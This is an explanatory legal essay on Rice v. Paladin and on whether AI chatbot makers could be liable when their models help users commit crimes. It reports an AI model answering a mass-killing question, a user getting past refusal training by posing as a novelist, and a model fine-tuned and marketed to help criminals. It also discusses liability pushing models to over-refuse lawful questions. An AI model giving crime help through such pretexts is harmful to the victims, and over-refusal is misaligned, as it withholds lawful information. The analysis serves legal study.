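# Rice v. Paladin and AI chatbots: liability for answers that help people commit crimes

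## The Hit Man case and why the publisher could be sued (1993–1999)

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed the families of three murder victims to sue Paladin Press, a Colorado publisher, over a manual for contract killers that the murderer had bought and followed. American courts had generally rejected suits that blamed a book, film or song for a crime, usually because the First Amendment limits civil damages for speech as well as criminal punishment. Since 2023, scholars and plaintiffs' lawyers have returned to the case to ask whether it applies to companies whose AI chatbots help someone commit a crime. The answer depends largely on why Paladin lost, and the facts of its case were unusual.

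### The book and the murders

Paladin published *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors* in 1983 under the pseudonym Rex Feral. The company's owner, Peder Lund, later told *60 Minutes* that the text began as a crime novel by a Florida housewife and became a manual to suit Paladin's readers. The 130-page book carried the description "an instruction book on murder" and sold about 13,000 copies, mostly by mail order.

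James Perry of Detroit ordered *Hit Man* and another Paladin book, on silencers, in January 1992. On March 3, 1993, he killed Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, who was quadriplegic, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired him. A trust held about $2 million for Trevor from a settlement over the injuries that had paralyzed him, and Lawrence would receive the money if Mildred and Trevor both died.

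According to Zer-Ilan's *The First Amendment and murder manuals*, Perry carried out twenty-two instructions from the two books. He found his client through a trusted acquaintance, took expense money in advance, stayed at a motel near the house, used the recommended type of rifle with a homemade silencer, and made the scene look like a burglary. Perry received a death sentence and Horn three life terms.

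### The claims and the stipulation

The families sued Paladin mainly for aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another person's wrongful act. Aiding and abetting can be a crime or grounds for damages. The families also claimed negligence, which means causing harm, even unintentionally, by failing to take reasonable care when the law requires it.

Criminal and civil aiding and abetting differ in the state of mind (mens rea) they require, meaning what a defendant must have intended, known or disregarded to be liable. A seller has general knowledge if they know that some customers will misuse a product, specific knowledge if they know that a particular customer plans a particular crime, and purpose if they want to help the crime happen. Luttig (1997), writing for the Fourth Circuit in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.*, assumed that Maryland requires purpose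 for criminal aiding and abetting but less for civil aiding and abetting, where it can be enough that the crime was a natural consequence of the help.

Paladin asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial based on undisputed facts. The two sides signed a stipulation, or statement of agreed facts, so that the judge could decide only the constitutional question. It bound them for that motion only. Paladin conceded that it had aimed its marketing at criminals and would-be criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use the books to plan and carry out murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. The families conceded that Paladin also marketed to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasize about crime. Both sides agreed that Paladin had no specific knowledge of Perry's plan.

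### The trial court rules for Paladin

Although the trial judge, Williams, found the book repellent, he ruled for the publisher. In an *Amended Memorandum Opinion* of September 6, 1996, he reasoned that speech loses protection only if it falls into one of a few recognized categories, and that the only plausible one here was incitement. The test for incitement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court reversed a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction for a speech at a rally. Under that test, a state may not punish a person for advocating crime unless the speech is directed to inciting imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

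*Hit Man* clearly did not meet that test, because nothing in it ordered anyone to kill at once, and Perry waited more than a year after he bought it. Williams also noted that 13,000 copies had led to one known use in ten years. He declined to create a new category of unprotected speech for words that aid and abet murder, and he found no reported case in which Maryland had extended its civil aiding-and-abetting law that far.

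### Why the Fourth Circuit reversed

A unanimous three-judge panel reversed on November 10, 1997 and sent the case back for trial. Luttig started from the rule that the First Amendment does not protect words that are an integral part of a crime. Extortion, solicitation, conspiracy and perjury all consist largely of words, and without this rule a state could not punish them. Courts had already applied the rule to instructions. In *United States v. Barnett* (1982) the Ninth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not automatically protect a man who sold instructions for making the drug PCP by mail. Several other circuits had upheld the convictions of tax protesters who taught audiences how to file false returns, even though the protesters had political motives and spoke at large public meetings.

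On this account, *Brandenburg* and its imminence requirement govern advocacy, while someone who gives instructions is liable because he supplied the means. Williams had read *Brandenburg* as protecting "mere teaching." Luttig pointed out that the Supreme Court's phrase was "mere abstract teaching," and that it referred to teaching that violence is morally right or necessary. A person can defend political murder without showing anyone how to commit it. Luttig conceded that the *Brandenburg* opinion is short and hard to parse, and that Williams's confusion was understandable.

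He then acknowledged that the First Amendment might require more for liability than Maryland tort law does, and might bar liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" of misuse. If publishers were liable whenever a crime was the natural consequence of their words, people who write for large, mixed audiences would have reason to withhold much lawful and useful information. The panel did not settle the exact standard, and held only that a specific purpose of helping others commit murder would satisfy any standard the First Amendment could impose.

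Paladin had stipulated to that purpose. Its lawyers had told Williams that "intended" meant only that the company knew some of its buyers would be criminals, and Williams had accepted that reading. The panel rejected it because one party cannot rewrite an agreed statement alone, especially when that party is asking for judgment without a trial.

Few later defendants will concede anything of the kind, so for them the alternative ground matters more. Even if Paladin had admitted only knowledge, Luttig wrote, a jury could have inferred purpose from four other kinds of evidence, taken together "if perhaps not individually":

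- The book announced its own purpose, in its subtitle and in its description of itself as a murder manual.
- It promoted murder throughout, addressing the reader as "you" and answering his likely doubts one after another. The First Amendment might forbid punishing that promotion by itself, but a jury could still treat it as evidence of what the publisher wanted.
- Paladin's marketing pointed to criminals. The catalogue promised to teach readers how to do the job without getting caught, and a jury could take its line about "academic study" as a joke. Buyers typically had to send for the catalogue through an advertisement in a magazine such as *Soldier of Fortune* and then order by post, which suggested a small and self-selected readership.
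- The book had no genuine lawful use. A jury could reject as implausible Paladin's suggestions that it informed the police or entertained the law-abiding.

The panel gave this as a separate reason to reverse, so it carries more weight than a passing remark. But three of the four items come from the content of a single text, and most would not apply to a defendant whose product plainly serves lawful purposes. The panel left the negligence claim for the trial court to consider first, and the case settled before any appeals court reviewed that claim.

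### How narrow the ruling is

Television networks, newspapers and other publishers had warned the court that no book or film would be safe if the suit went ahead. Luttig answered that only "the rarest case" would include evidence, outside the speech itself, that a publisher meant to assist crime. He wrote that Paladin's admissions and the character of its book "render this case unique in the law." In his view, news reports could never support this kind of liability, however explicit they were. He thought a claim over a manual about activity that is lawful, or lawful in some circumstances, would have little chance of reaching a jury without substantial confirmation of specific intent, calling the chances "remote indeed."

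The earlier media cases fit that prediction, and Williams had relied on several of them. In *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987), the Fifth Circuit overturned a jury award over a magazine article about autoerotic asphyxia, a practice that had killed an adolescent. In *Olivia N. v. NBC* (1981), a California court ruled against a girl whose attackers had imitated a rape scene in a television drama. *McCollum v. CBS* (1988) concerned a suicide and Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution," and the court found no command in the lyrics. A federal court in Georgia reached the same result on the same song in *Waller v. Osbourne* (1991). None of the defendants in these four cases had admitted to wanting the harm.

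Courts did allow damages in a few suits, for reasons that had little to do with depicting violence. The magazine *Soldier of Fortune* printed "gun for hire" advertisements, and commercial advertising receives less protection than other speech. A California radio station repeatedly encouraged its listeners to race each other to find a disc jockey, and one listener forced another driver off the road.

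### The settlement

In April 1998 the Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as Reid (1998) reported in *Top Court Declines To Halt Paladin 'Hit Man' Suit*. The refusal was not a ruling on the merits, but it left the Fourth Circuit's decision in place and returned the case to the trial court.

Lawyers announced a multimillion-dollar settlement on a Friday in May 1999, three days before a Maryland jury was due to hear the case. Paladin also agreed to stop selling *Hit Man* and to give money to two charities. *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (Publishers Weekly, 1999) put the rumored sum at around $5 million and reported Paladin's complaint that its insurer would not risk a trial. Lee Levine, a lawyer for the publisher, told the Los Angeles Times that the insurers were probably nervous after the Columbine school shooting a month earlier (*Publisher of 'Hit Man'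 Manual Agrees to Settle Suit Over Triple Slaying*). The judge had refused to postpone the trial.

No jury ever found Paladin liable. The Fourth Circuit decided only that a jury could, so both publications were wrong to describe the outcome as the first time a publisher had been "held" liable for a reader's crime.

Levine feared, with some reason, that other courts would read the decision broadly. In 1998 a Louisiana appeals court cited the decision when it let a shooting victim sue director Oliver Stone over the film *Natural Born Killers*, although the state's courts eventually dismissed the suit.

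### Volokh's criticism and the case for the ruling

Eugene Volokh, a free-speech scholar at UCLA, made the fullest criticism of the court's reasoning in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005). He classed most information that helps criminals as "dual-use," like knives or chemicals, because some buyers will misuse it, others will not, and the seller usually cannot tell them apart. Aiding-and-abetting law developed around defendants who knew they were helping a particular person commit a crime and could refuse that person while still serving everyone else. Volokh wrote that applying it to dual-use speech sold to strangers would be "a significant extension of the law, not just an application." He thought even murder manuals may have some entertainment value for people who will never kill anyone.

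Volokh also doubts that the law should draw the line at purpose. Purpose is hard to prove, and courts may end up guessing at it. He gives the example of a retired burglar who tells a friend how to open a safe while hoping the friend will drop the plan. The burglar has no criminal purpose, but his advice is just as useful to the friend as if he did, and Volokh thinks it deserves no more protection. He would instead ask whether speech is single-use in practice, either because the speaker knows that these particular listeners plan a crime or because the information has almost no lawful use.

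The Fourth Circuit's recent decisions are consistent with part of this. In *United States v. Arthur* (December 2025), the court upheld a federal ban on teaching someone to make explosives while knowing that he intends to use them in a violent crime. In excerpts published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judges liken such lessons to aiding and abetting. A month later, the same court vacated the convictions of Ali Al-Timimi, a Virginia lecturer on Islam (Wynn, 2026). Al-Timimi had encouraged crimes but had given advice only "in quite general terms," as quoted in Law360's *4th Circ. Frees Man Convicted For Speech After 9/11*.

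Rodney Smolla, the First Amendment scholar who argued the families' appeal, defended *Rice* as a rule about people who spread information with the intent to assist criminals. Luttig had warned that if a wide audience protected a publisher from liability, anyone could publish plans for poisoning a city's water supply while admitting that they aimed to help someone do it. That argument is persuasive where the publisher has admitted the aim, but weaker on the alternative ground, where a jury would have had to find that a book also marketed to novelists and police officers was really meant for murderers. Luttig replied that the families had conceded only whom Paladin was trying to reach and had never agreed that the book had any value to those other readers, a point that a trial would have tested.

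The Supreme Court has never directly decided how far the First Amendment protects instructions for crime, so courts outside the Fourth Circuit can disagree with *Rice*. As of 2005, Volokh counted two federal appeals decisions that had applied *Brandenburg* even to speech meant to facilitate crime.

Five features of the case made liability possible:

- Paladin admitted, for purposes of the motion, that it meant to help people commit murder for hire.
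- A jury could find that the book had a single use, which was to help murderers.
- A human author wrote the text and a publisher chose to sell it, so a jury could look for intent in the words and in the decision to market them.
- The instructions were detailed and covered every stage of the crime, from finding a client to hiding the evidence.
- Perry bought the book and followed it closely, and Paladin conceded that it had assisted him.

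## Whether a chatbot's maker has the intent the law requires (scholarship from 2023)

Paladin could be sued because a jury could find that it wanted to help murderers. The maker of a general-purpose model, an AI system built to answer almost any kind of request, is unlikely to admit to wanting that. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) applies *Rice* to a hypothetical chatbot. A user asks a model for a technical manual on becoming a hit man, follows the steps almost exactly, kills someone, and points to the model when the police catch him. *Rice* is precedent for holding a human author of the same manual liable, but no human wrote this one.

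Legal scholars writing in 2023 argue that a model has no state of mind and cannot pay damages, so plaintiffs will sue the company that runs it. Courts would probably treat designing a system that responds to prompts as a voluntary act by the company, even though nobody there decides how to answer any particular prompt. It is harder to show what the people who trained and released the model knew or wanted.

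### The "Paladin-Taamneh standard"

Henderson and colleagues read *Rice* together with two Supreme Court decisions from 2023. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, relatives of victims of an ISIS attack on the Reina nightclub in Istanbul sued social media companies under a federal statute that lets Americans injured by international terrorism claim damages. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms and that the platforms' algorithms recommended ISIS content. The Court ruled for the companies because ISIS had used standard features and the plaintiffs could not show a sufficient connection between the algorithms and this attack.

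The defendant in *United States v. Hansen* was convicted of encouraging noncitizens to stay in the country illegally. He had taken nearly $2 million from them by falsely telling them that "adult adoption" would make them citizens. The Court found the statute constitutional only because it read the law narrowly, to cover purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts that the defendant knows to be illegal. On that reading, Henderson and colleagues write, OpenAI would probably not be liable if bad advice from ChatGPT led an immigrant to overstay a visa, unless the company had set out to mislead people.

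They call the resulting test the "Paladin-Taamneh standard" and expect it to rule out liability "in all but the most extreme AI cases." Negligence does not satisfy it, and general knowledge that a model sometimes gives criminals dangerous advice probably does not either. Such knowledge is easy to prove, since OpenAI's safety team reported that early versions of GPT-4 readily answered a question about how to kill the most people with one dollar. But if general knowledge were enough, any company that tested its model and found such flaws could become an accomplice to every later crime in which the model helped.

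The combined standard is stricter than *Rice* alone, which left open whether knowledge could ever be enough. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal statute, so state courts can define civil aiding and abetting for themselves, within whatever limits the First Amendment sets. The Court also indicated that if the companies had "consciously and selectively" promoted one terrorist group's content, their help would have been more direct and substantial, and weaker proof of their state of mind might have been enough.

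A chatbot that fits a plan to one user's target and budget gives more direct help than a website that hosts a video. But the company offers the same service to everyone, and nobody there selected this user. The chatbot's tailoring therefore helps plaintiffs only if a court treats it as the company's own choice.

### The same answer from three companies

If a user gets a workable plan for a killing from a chatbot and carries it out, the company's legal position depends on how it trained and sold the model.

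A company might train its general-purpose model to refuse requests for help with a murder, and a user might still get a plan by saying it is for a crime novel. Only the user knows about the crime. The company knows in general that some disguised requests get through, but no employee sees the conversation. Two of the facts that exposed Paladin to liability are present: the instructions are detailed, and the killer follows them. But the company has admitted nothing, its product has many lawful uses, and the refusal training is evidence that it did not want this result. Henderson and colleagues add that a court might blame the user instead of the company if the user found an elaborate way around the safeguards, but claiming to be writing a novel is a simple one.

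The authors' own example of possible liability involves fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples or ratings to change how a model responds. A company tells the employees who rate its model's answers to make sure the model is always helpful, with no exception for crime, so they reward good answers to criminal requests. The authors think liability would most likely come from a lapse of this kind, because an agent of the company, following instructions, has knowingly made the model better at helping criminals. They expect such cases to be rare.

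The raters in this example read criminal requests and approved the answers, so they knew more than the general fact that misuse happens. They still knew nothing about this killer, and the company presumably wanted an obedient product rather than a murder. This shows knowledge without clear purpose, and the court in *Rice* did not say that was enough. A plaintiff would have a stronger case with internal messages showing that managers had discussed the criminal requests and kept the instruction anyway.

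Finally, suppose that someone fine-tunes an existing model on material about killing and hiding evidence, then advertises it to criminals. This seller does not need to know any buyer's plan, just as Paladin did not know Perry's. A jury can infer purpose from the seller's decisions about training material and advertising, and the product has little lawful use. The seller meets every condition of *Rice* except the stipulation, and the Fourth Circuit's alternative ground does not require one. Henderson and colleagues also think liability is possible here, if the plaintiff can prove the state of mind. The maker of the original model would have a much stronger defense, because the criminal purpose came from the seller.

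Some products fall between these examples. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, notes that some developers advertise "uncensored" models. A model that never refuses may appeal to novelists and security researchers as well as criminals, so the word alone is weak evidence that the developer wants to help with murder.

### Gun makers and internet providers

The Supreme Court has since decided two more cases about companies whose customers break the law. In the first, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) explains that a federal statute bars most suits against gun makers, with an exception for harm caused by a knowing violation of the laws on selling or marketing firearms. To fit the exception, Mexico argued that the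 companies had aided and abetted dealers who sold guns unlawfully to traffickers. The Court unanimously held in June 2025 that the complaint did not plausibly allege this. According to Celis (2025), a legal scholar at Maastricht University, Mexico's basic theory was that the companies had failed to take reasonable care to prevent trafficking. A plaintiff who can show only that a chatbot company was careless would have the same difficulty establishing that the company aided and abetted a crime.

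*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, was about music piracy. Sony and other music companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers online for the revenue while cutting off customers who did not pay, and a jury awarded them $1 billion (Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026)). The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable for its customers' infringement only if it induced the infringement or supplied a service tailored to it. Cox had done neither, and internet access has substantial lawful uses (Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but would have preserved other grounds for liability (AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in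 Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026)).

If courts applied the *Cox* test to crime, the seller who advertises to criminals would fail it and the company with refusal training would pass. The company that rewards every answer would probably pass too, because training a model to comply with every request doesn't tailor it to crime. The raters example therefore looks weaker for plaintiffs than it did in 2023.

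The notices to Cox concerned particular subscribers, so Cox had something close to specific knowledge, but the Court still required intent. This gives plaintiffs a reason to avoid aiding-and-abetting claims even when they can prove that a company received a warning. One suit against OpenAI, which The Volokh Conspiracy described in April 2026, relies on warnings about a named user but alleges negligent entrustment, a form of negligence.

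*Cox* differs from a chatbot case because it concerned copyright and because Cox carried other people's data, while a chatbot composes the instructions. Neither ruling decided what the First Amendment requires, and neither controls how states define torts. But together with *Taamneh*, they show that the Court is reluctant to hold the supplier of a widely used product responsible just because it knew that some customers would misuse it.

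### Safety work as evidence of knowledge

Companies look for dangerous answers by "red teaming," which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and then fine-tune the model to stop giving them. Henderson and colleagues point out that this work makes harmful answers less common but creates a legal risk, because it leaves records, which a company that never looked would not have, showing that the company knew its model could produce such answers.

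The paper offers two partial replies. In a negligence case, safety work can count as reasonable care and so protect the company. Courts could also make ignorance less useful through the doctrine of willful blindness, which treats a defendant almost as if he knew a fact when he believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. If courts accepted general knowledge as enough, companies would gain even less from not looking, because every company now knows that models can produce harmful speech. The paper treats the question as unresolved.

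Neither reply is complete. Reasonable care is a defense to negligence, but it does not by itself answer a claim of knowing assistance. The authors themselves suggest that willful blindness may help where a company knows about specific instances of behavior connected to the crime, but most companies will know nothing about the particular user. The risk is also greatest under a standard between negligence and purpose. If plaintiffs must prove purpose, as in *Cox*, a record of trying to prevent criminal use is among the best evidence a company could have.

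In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan favors negligence liability for AI developers. But he expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, which society depends heavily on them to find, and he thinks no change in liability rules will eliminate this problem. He proposes regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate properly.

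### The federal ban on weapons instruction

For bombs and weapons of mass destruction, Congress has already made knowledge enough in one situation. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb online. Congress responded, after several failed attempts, with 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), enacted in 1999. As Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) sets out, the statute creates two offenses:

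- teaching or distributing information about making or using these weapons, with the intent that someone use it for a federal crime of violence;
- teaching or giving such information to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence.

The statute covers chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as explosives, but advice about ordinary handguns and rifles mostly falls outside it. Companies can be fined up to $500,000, and individuals can be sentenced to up to 20 years in prison.

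A chatbot company would rarely be guilty of the intent offense. Where the law requires purpose, Volokh writes, an AI company would be immune unless the employees responsible for the software were deliberately trying to promote crime through it. The second offense, which the Fourth Circuit upheld in *Arthur*, fits a chatbot better than a book. A chatbot user may type that he wants to blow up a particular building and then ask how, which discloses the intent that the statute requires the teacher to know about. A publisher seldom learns what a buyer plans to do.

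It is unclear, though, whether anyone "knows" this fact if only software has processed the message. If a model has no state of mind, as Henderson and colleagues argue, prosecutors would need to show that someone at the company knew. They might be able to if an automated filter flagged the conversation and an employee read it and let the model keep answering. A company that suspected the plan and deliberately avoided reading the conversation might be willfully blind. If the user hid his plan, the company would not know about it.

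This again discourages companies from reviewing conversations, because doing so could give them the knowledge needed to convict them. A company that learns of a user's plan can avoid the crime by cutting the user off. Because Section 842(p) is a criminal statute, victims seeking damages would need a separate claim, although courts often treat the violation of a safety law as evidence of negligence.

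### Negligence and its limits

Negligence avoids the search for intent altogether, but courts have been reluctant to apply it to published information.

The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people ate wild mushrooms that an encyclopedia had identified as safe, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit rejected their negligence and product-liability claims against the publisher. The Free Speech Center's *How Does the First Amendment Govern Liability for AI* explains that the court feared the threat of lawsuits would discourage people from publishing their ideas. Volokh points out in *Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies* (2023) that the court left open claims for fraudulent, intentional or malicious misrepresentation.

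*Winter* involved false information that hurt its readers, whereas instructions for a crime are usually accurate and used to hurt someone else. That makes a negligence claim harder in one respect, because the injury depends on a criminal's choice to act on the instructions. Volokh thinks courts might impose liability for knowingly distributing such instructions but are unlikely to impose it for negligence.

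Other cases are more favorable to plaintiffs. Courts have applied strict liability, which requires no fault, to the publishers of faulty aeronautical charts. In *Randi W. v. Muroc* (1997), a California court allowed a student to sue the former employers of a school administrator who had sexually assaulted her, because their misleadingly positive references had helped him get the job. Careless words to one person can therefore create liability to a stranger, although the words in that case were false. An AI company also has a more practical way to prevent harm than a publisher in *Winter*'s position, which would have had to check every fact in somebody else's book, because the company designs, tests and updates the system that produces the answers.

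Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, asks in "Negligent AI Speech" (2023) when an AI company owes anyone a duty of care. Without a duty, a case fails early, even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness and causation. In her introduction, published by The Volokh Conspiracy, she notes that AI concentrates the production of careless speech in a few rich companies, and concludes that existing duty rules could be too broad, too narrow or both. Margot Kaminski's review in Jotwell (2024) describes Bambauer's analogies. The company should generally not be liable for a chatbot's errors if the chatbot is like a book, but may owe more care if it is like a doctor or lawyer. Courts might also compare it to a precocious child who wanders off, and ask whether the company supervised it properly.

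Bambauer would start from the presumption that AI output deserves the same treatment as Google search results or mass media, according to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications (2023). This makes sense when a chatbot repeats a fact anyone could look up, but less so when it spends an hour adapting a plan to one person's circumstances. The professional analogy also has a weakness, because a professional normally owes a duty to the client, and a murder victim is a stranger. California's *Tarasoff* case created an exception, leading many states to require therapists to warn or protect people whom a patient threatens. An essay in Lawfare raises the possibility of a similar duty for AI companies that determine a user is dangerous. The child analogy, which Bambauer calls "strained," may be the most useful for crimes against third parties, because a court applying it would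 examine what the company did to find and prevent recurring harms.

### Judging AI by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose a more general solution. When an actor has no intentions, or they are hard to discover, the law already either presumes an intention, for example that people intend the consequences of their acts, or ignores intention and measures conduct against a standard such as reasonable care. Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. Where the law requires proof that a human being acted with recklessness, knowledge or purpose, it would instead require the people who design and run an AI program to act reasonably.

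Ayres and Balkin justify their position by arguing that intent requirements exist to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court required proof that a defendant prosecuted for threats had some awareness of their threatening character, because people who fear punishment may censor their own lawful speech. A program has no such fear. Ayres and Balkin also answer the objection that users have a First Amendment right to receive information. They say protection is generally the same whether it rests on the rights of speakers or of listeners. For example, a newspaper that knowingly libels a public figure is liable even if readers wanted the story.

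The argument about fear is incomplete, because companies can be deterred even if programs cannot. A company that risks paying damages for a killing could make its model refuse questions about poisons, locks or police methods, even though most people who ask them are not criminals. Luttig had the same concern in *Rice* when he doubted that foreseeable misuse should be enough for liability. The libel example does not answer this concern, because readers have little legitimate interest in deliberate lies, while accurate information about chemistry is useful to many people. Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard would reduce the problem, because a court could weigh those lawful uses, but cautious companies might still make their models refuse too much.

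Ayres and Balkin apply their theory only to defamation and copyright. Henderson and colleagues also propose an objective test, but for false speech. Under their test, a company would be liable only if it failed to follow standard practices for reducing the risk when designing its system. Extending either proposal to accurate information about crime would require another argument. Courts may resist even the existing versions. Kaminski doubts whether product-liability claims over AI defamation will survive the Supreme Court's recent emphasis on state of mind, although she thinks *Counterman* leaves some room for them.

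Newer proposals try to distinguish among kinds of AI behavior. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) suggests factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. When a model does something closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime, he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the company was careless.

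Under Ramakrishnan's rule, much would depend on what the user told the model. A person who writes a murder plan for someone who has said he intends to kill is an accomplice, so a model that does the same would probably count as one. A person who honestly believes he is helping a novelist has committed no crime. If the killer had posed as a novelist, the victim's family would still have to prove that the company should have built a model that was harder to fool.

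## Whose speech a chatbot's answer is: the First Amendment, Section 230 and Garcia (2023 to early 2026)

A company whose carelessness or knowledge would otherwise make it liable may still be protected by the First Amendment or Section 230. The First Amendment limits damages for speech. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. Both defenses depend partly on whose words a chatbot's answer contains. That question never came up in the case over *Hit Man*, which had a human author.

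### Three arguments for protecting AI output

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally covers what chatbots produce. They accept that a model has no rights of its own and base their argument on the rights of the people who make and use it.

One argument is that a chatbot's answers are protected as its creators' speech. An AI company chooses the training data and pays people to rate answers, and these choices shape what the model produces, much as a newspaper publisher shapes the paper by hiring reporters. Volokh and colleagues are not sure the comparison holds, because nobody at the company has written or seen most of the answers, and some would surprise the people who trained the model. The argument may also protect too much, since many business decisions, such as whom to hire, affect a company's speech without deserving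 protection themselves. The argument is stronger for a small group that carefully tunes a model to express the group's own views.

The First Amendment also protects users' right to receive information, and this right does not depend on who the speaker is. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the recipients' rights, so it did not matter whether a foreign government had First Amendment rights. Similarly, people have a protected interest in reading Machiavelli even though dead authors have no constitutional rights. By the same reasoning, a state could not forbid chatbots to criticize the government or discuss abortion.

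Finally, people use chatbots to research and draft their own speech. Several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects recording the police in public, because the footage can later become part of what someone says. Volokh and colleagues would treat a chatbot as a similar tool.

They consider the listeners' argument the strongest, since a court that accepts it may never have to decide whether the company is speaking. But their article does not discuss *Rice*, and even if chatbot answers are generally protected, the exceptions to the First Amendment still apply. Volokh's 2024 essay on AI liability assumes this and treats defamation as one such exception. *Hit Man* had thousands of readers with a right to receive information, yet the Fourth Circuit let the families sue its publisher. Listeners' rights can show that the First Amendment applies to a chatbot's answer, but they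 don't determine whether the answer counts as aiding a crime.

### The argument that nobody is speaking

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, replies in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. He worries that strong protection would defeat laws against models that can help make pathogens or attack infrastructure. He argues that a video-game designer builds a particular story into the software, but ChatGPT's developers built a system that can express almost anything, including opinions they would reject. He compares them to parents, who do not speak through their children. In his view, users are not the speakers either, because they want an answer they have not already thought of. He also argues that a corporation has speech rights only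 through the people in it, so it cannot claim words that none of them expressed.

Salib allows for a weaker form of listeners' rights. The government could restrict what people hear from a speaker without rights if it had a "legitimate" and "bona fide" interest. Where people use a model to compose their own speech, he would apply intermediate scrutiny, a somewhat more demanding test. The "bona fide" language echoes *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Supreme Court let the government keep out a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. That case is a doubtful model for chatbots, because courts defer to the government far more on immigration than on reading matter. *Lamont*, which the readers won, is closer because it involved printed material for people inside the country.

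Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that users generally have only a weak right to receive AI output, or none. They say speech requires a human who intends to convey something. Someone who paints a portrait on the sidewalk is expressing himself, but if he accidentally spills paint on a sheet of paper, a police officer may throw the paper away. They argue that nobody at an AI company intends the particular words a model produces, so there is no speech for the user to receive. They add that smoke detectors and doorbells also convey information, and nobody thinks the First Amendment protects it.

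The reply based on listeners' rights is that a government that stops chatbots from criticizing the governor is trying to control what people think, unlike one that regulates smoke detectors. Such censorship endangers readers equally whether a human or a machine wrote the criticism. Mei (2026), in *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, is troubled by how often the First Amendment now blocks regulation, but still concludes that existing doctrine protects AI-generated content despite its harms.

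If courts adopted Salib's view, plaintiffs would need *Rice* much less. A victim's family could rely on ordinary tort rules, including negligence, without the First Amendment limits that concerned the Fourth Circuit, and the interests of other users would be a smaller obstacle. Atkinson and colleagues set aside the case of a developer who deliberately trains a model to do harm. *Rice* could reach that developer even if the model's output were speech.

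### How far Section 230 covers generated text

Section 230 can end a case before a court considers anyone's state of mind. The Fourth Circuit became the first appellate court to interpret it in *Zeran v. America Online*, two days after deciding *Rice*. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), filed by the free-speech group the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, says that *Zeran* protected services even when they knew a user's content was unlawful, and that hundreds of courts followed it. A website that hosts a stranger's murder manual therefore has protection that Paladin, as a book publisher, lacked. However, the statute does not affect federal criminal law, so it would not block a federal prosecution for teaching someone to make a bomb.

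Section 230 protects a service only for information from another "information content provider," which the statute defines as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part," for creating or developing it. Under the material contribution test that courts apply, a service loses protection if it helped create what makes the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website could be liable for requiring users to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children, and for using the answers to match them with housing. The site kept its protection for whatever users wrote in an open comment box.

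Section 230 clearly protects search results. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search result had run his name together with a reference to someone else's child-indecency case. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Google, which had only shortened and displayed text others had written.

Section 230 is harder to apply to newly generated text. At the argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* in February 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch said that AI can generate poetry and polemics, that this goes beyond choosing or digesting existing content, and that such output is not protected. He was setting up a question about recommendations, and the Court decided the case without interpreting Section 230, so his remark has no legal force. Jess Miers, then a lawyer at the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, argued in Techdirt the following month that Section 230 does protect chatbot output.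 She compared chatbots to search excerpts and autocomplete because they respond to prompts using patterns learned from other people's writing.

In June 2023, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to exclude claims involving generative AI from Section 230, but it did not pass. The bill does not settle what the existing statute means, because legislators may propose a bill either to change the law or to remove doubt about it.

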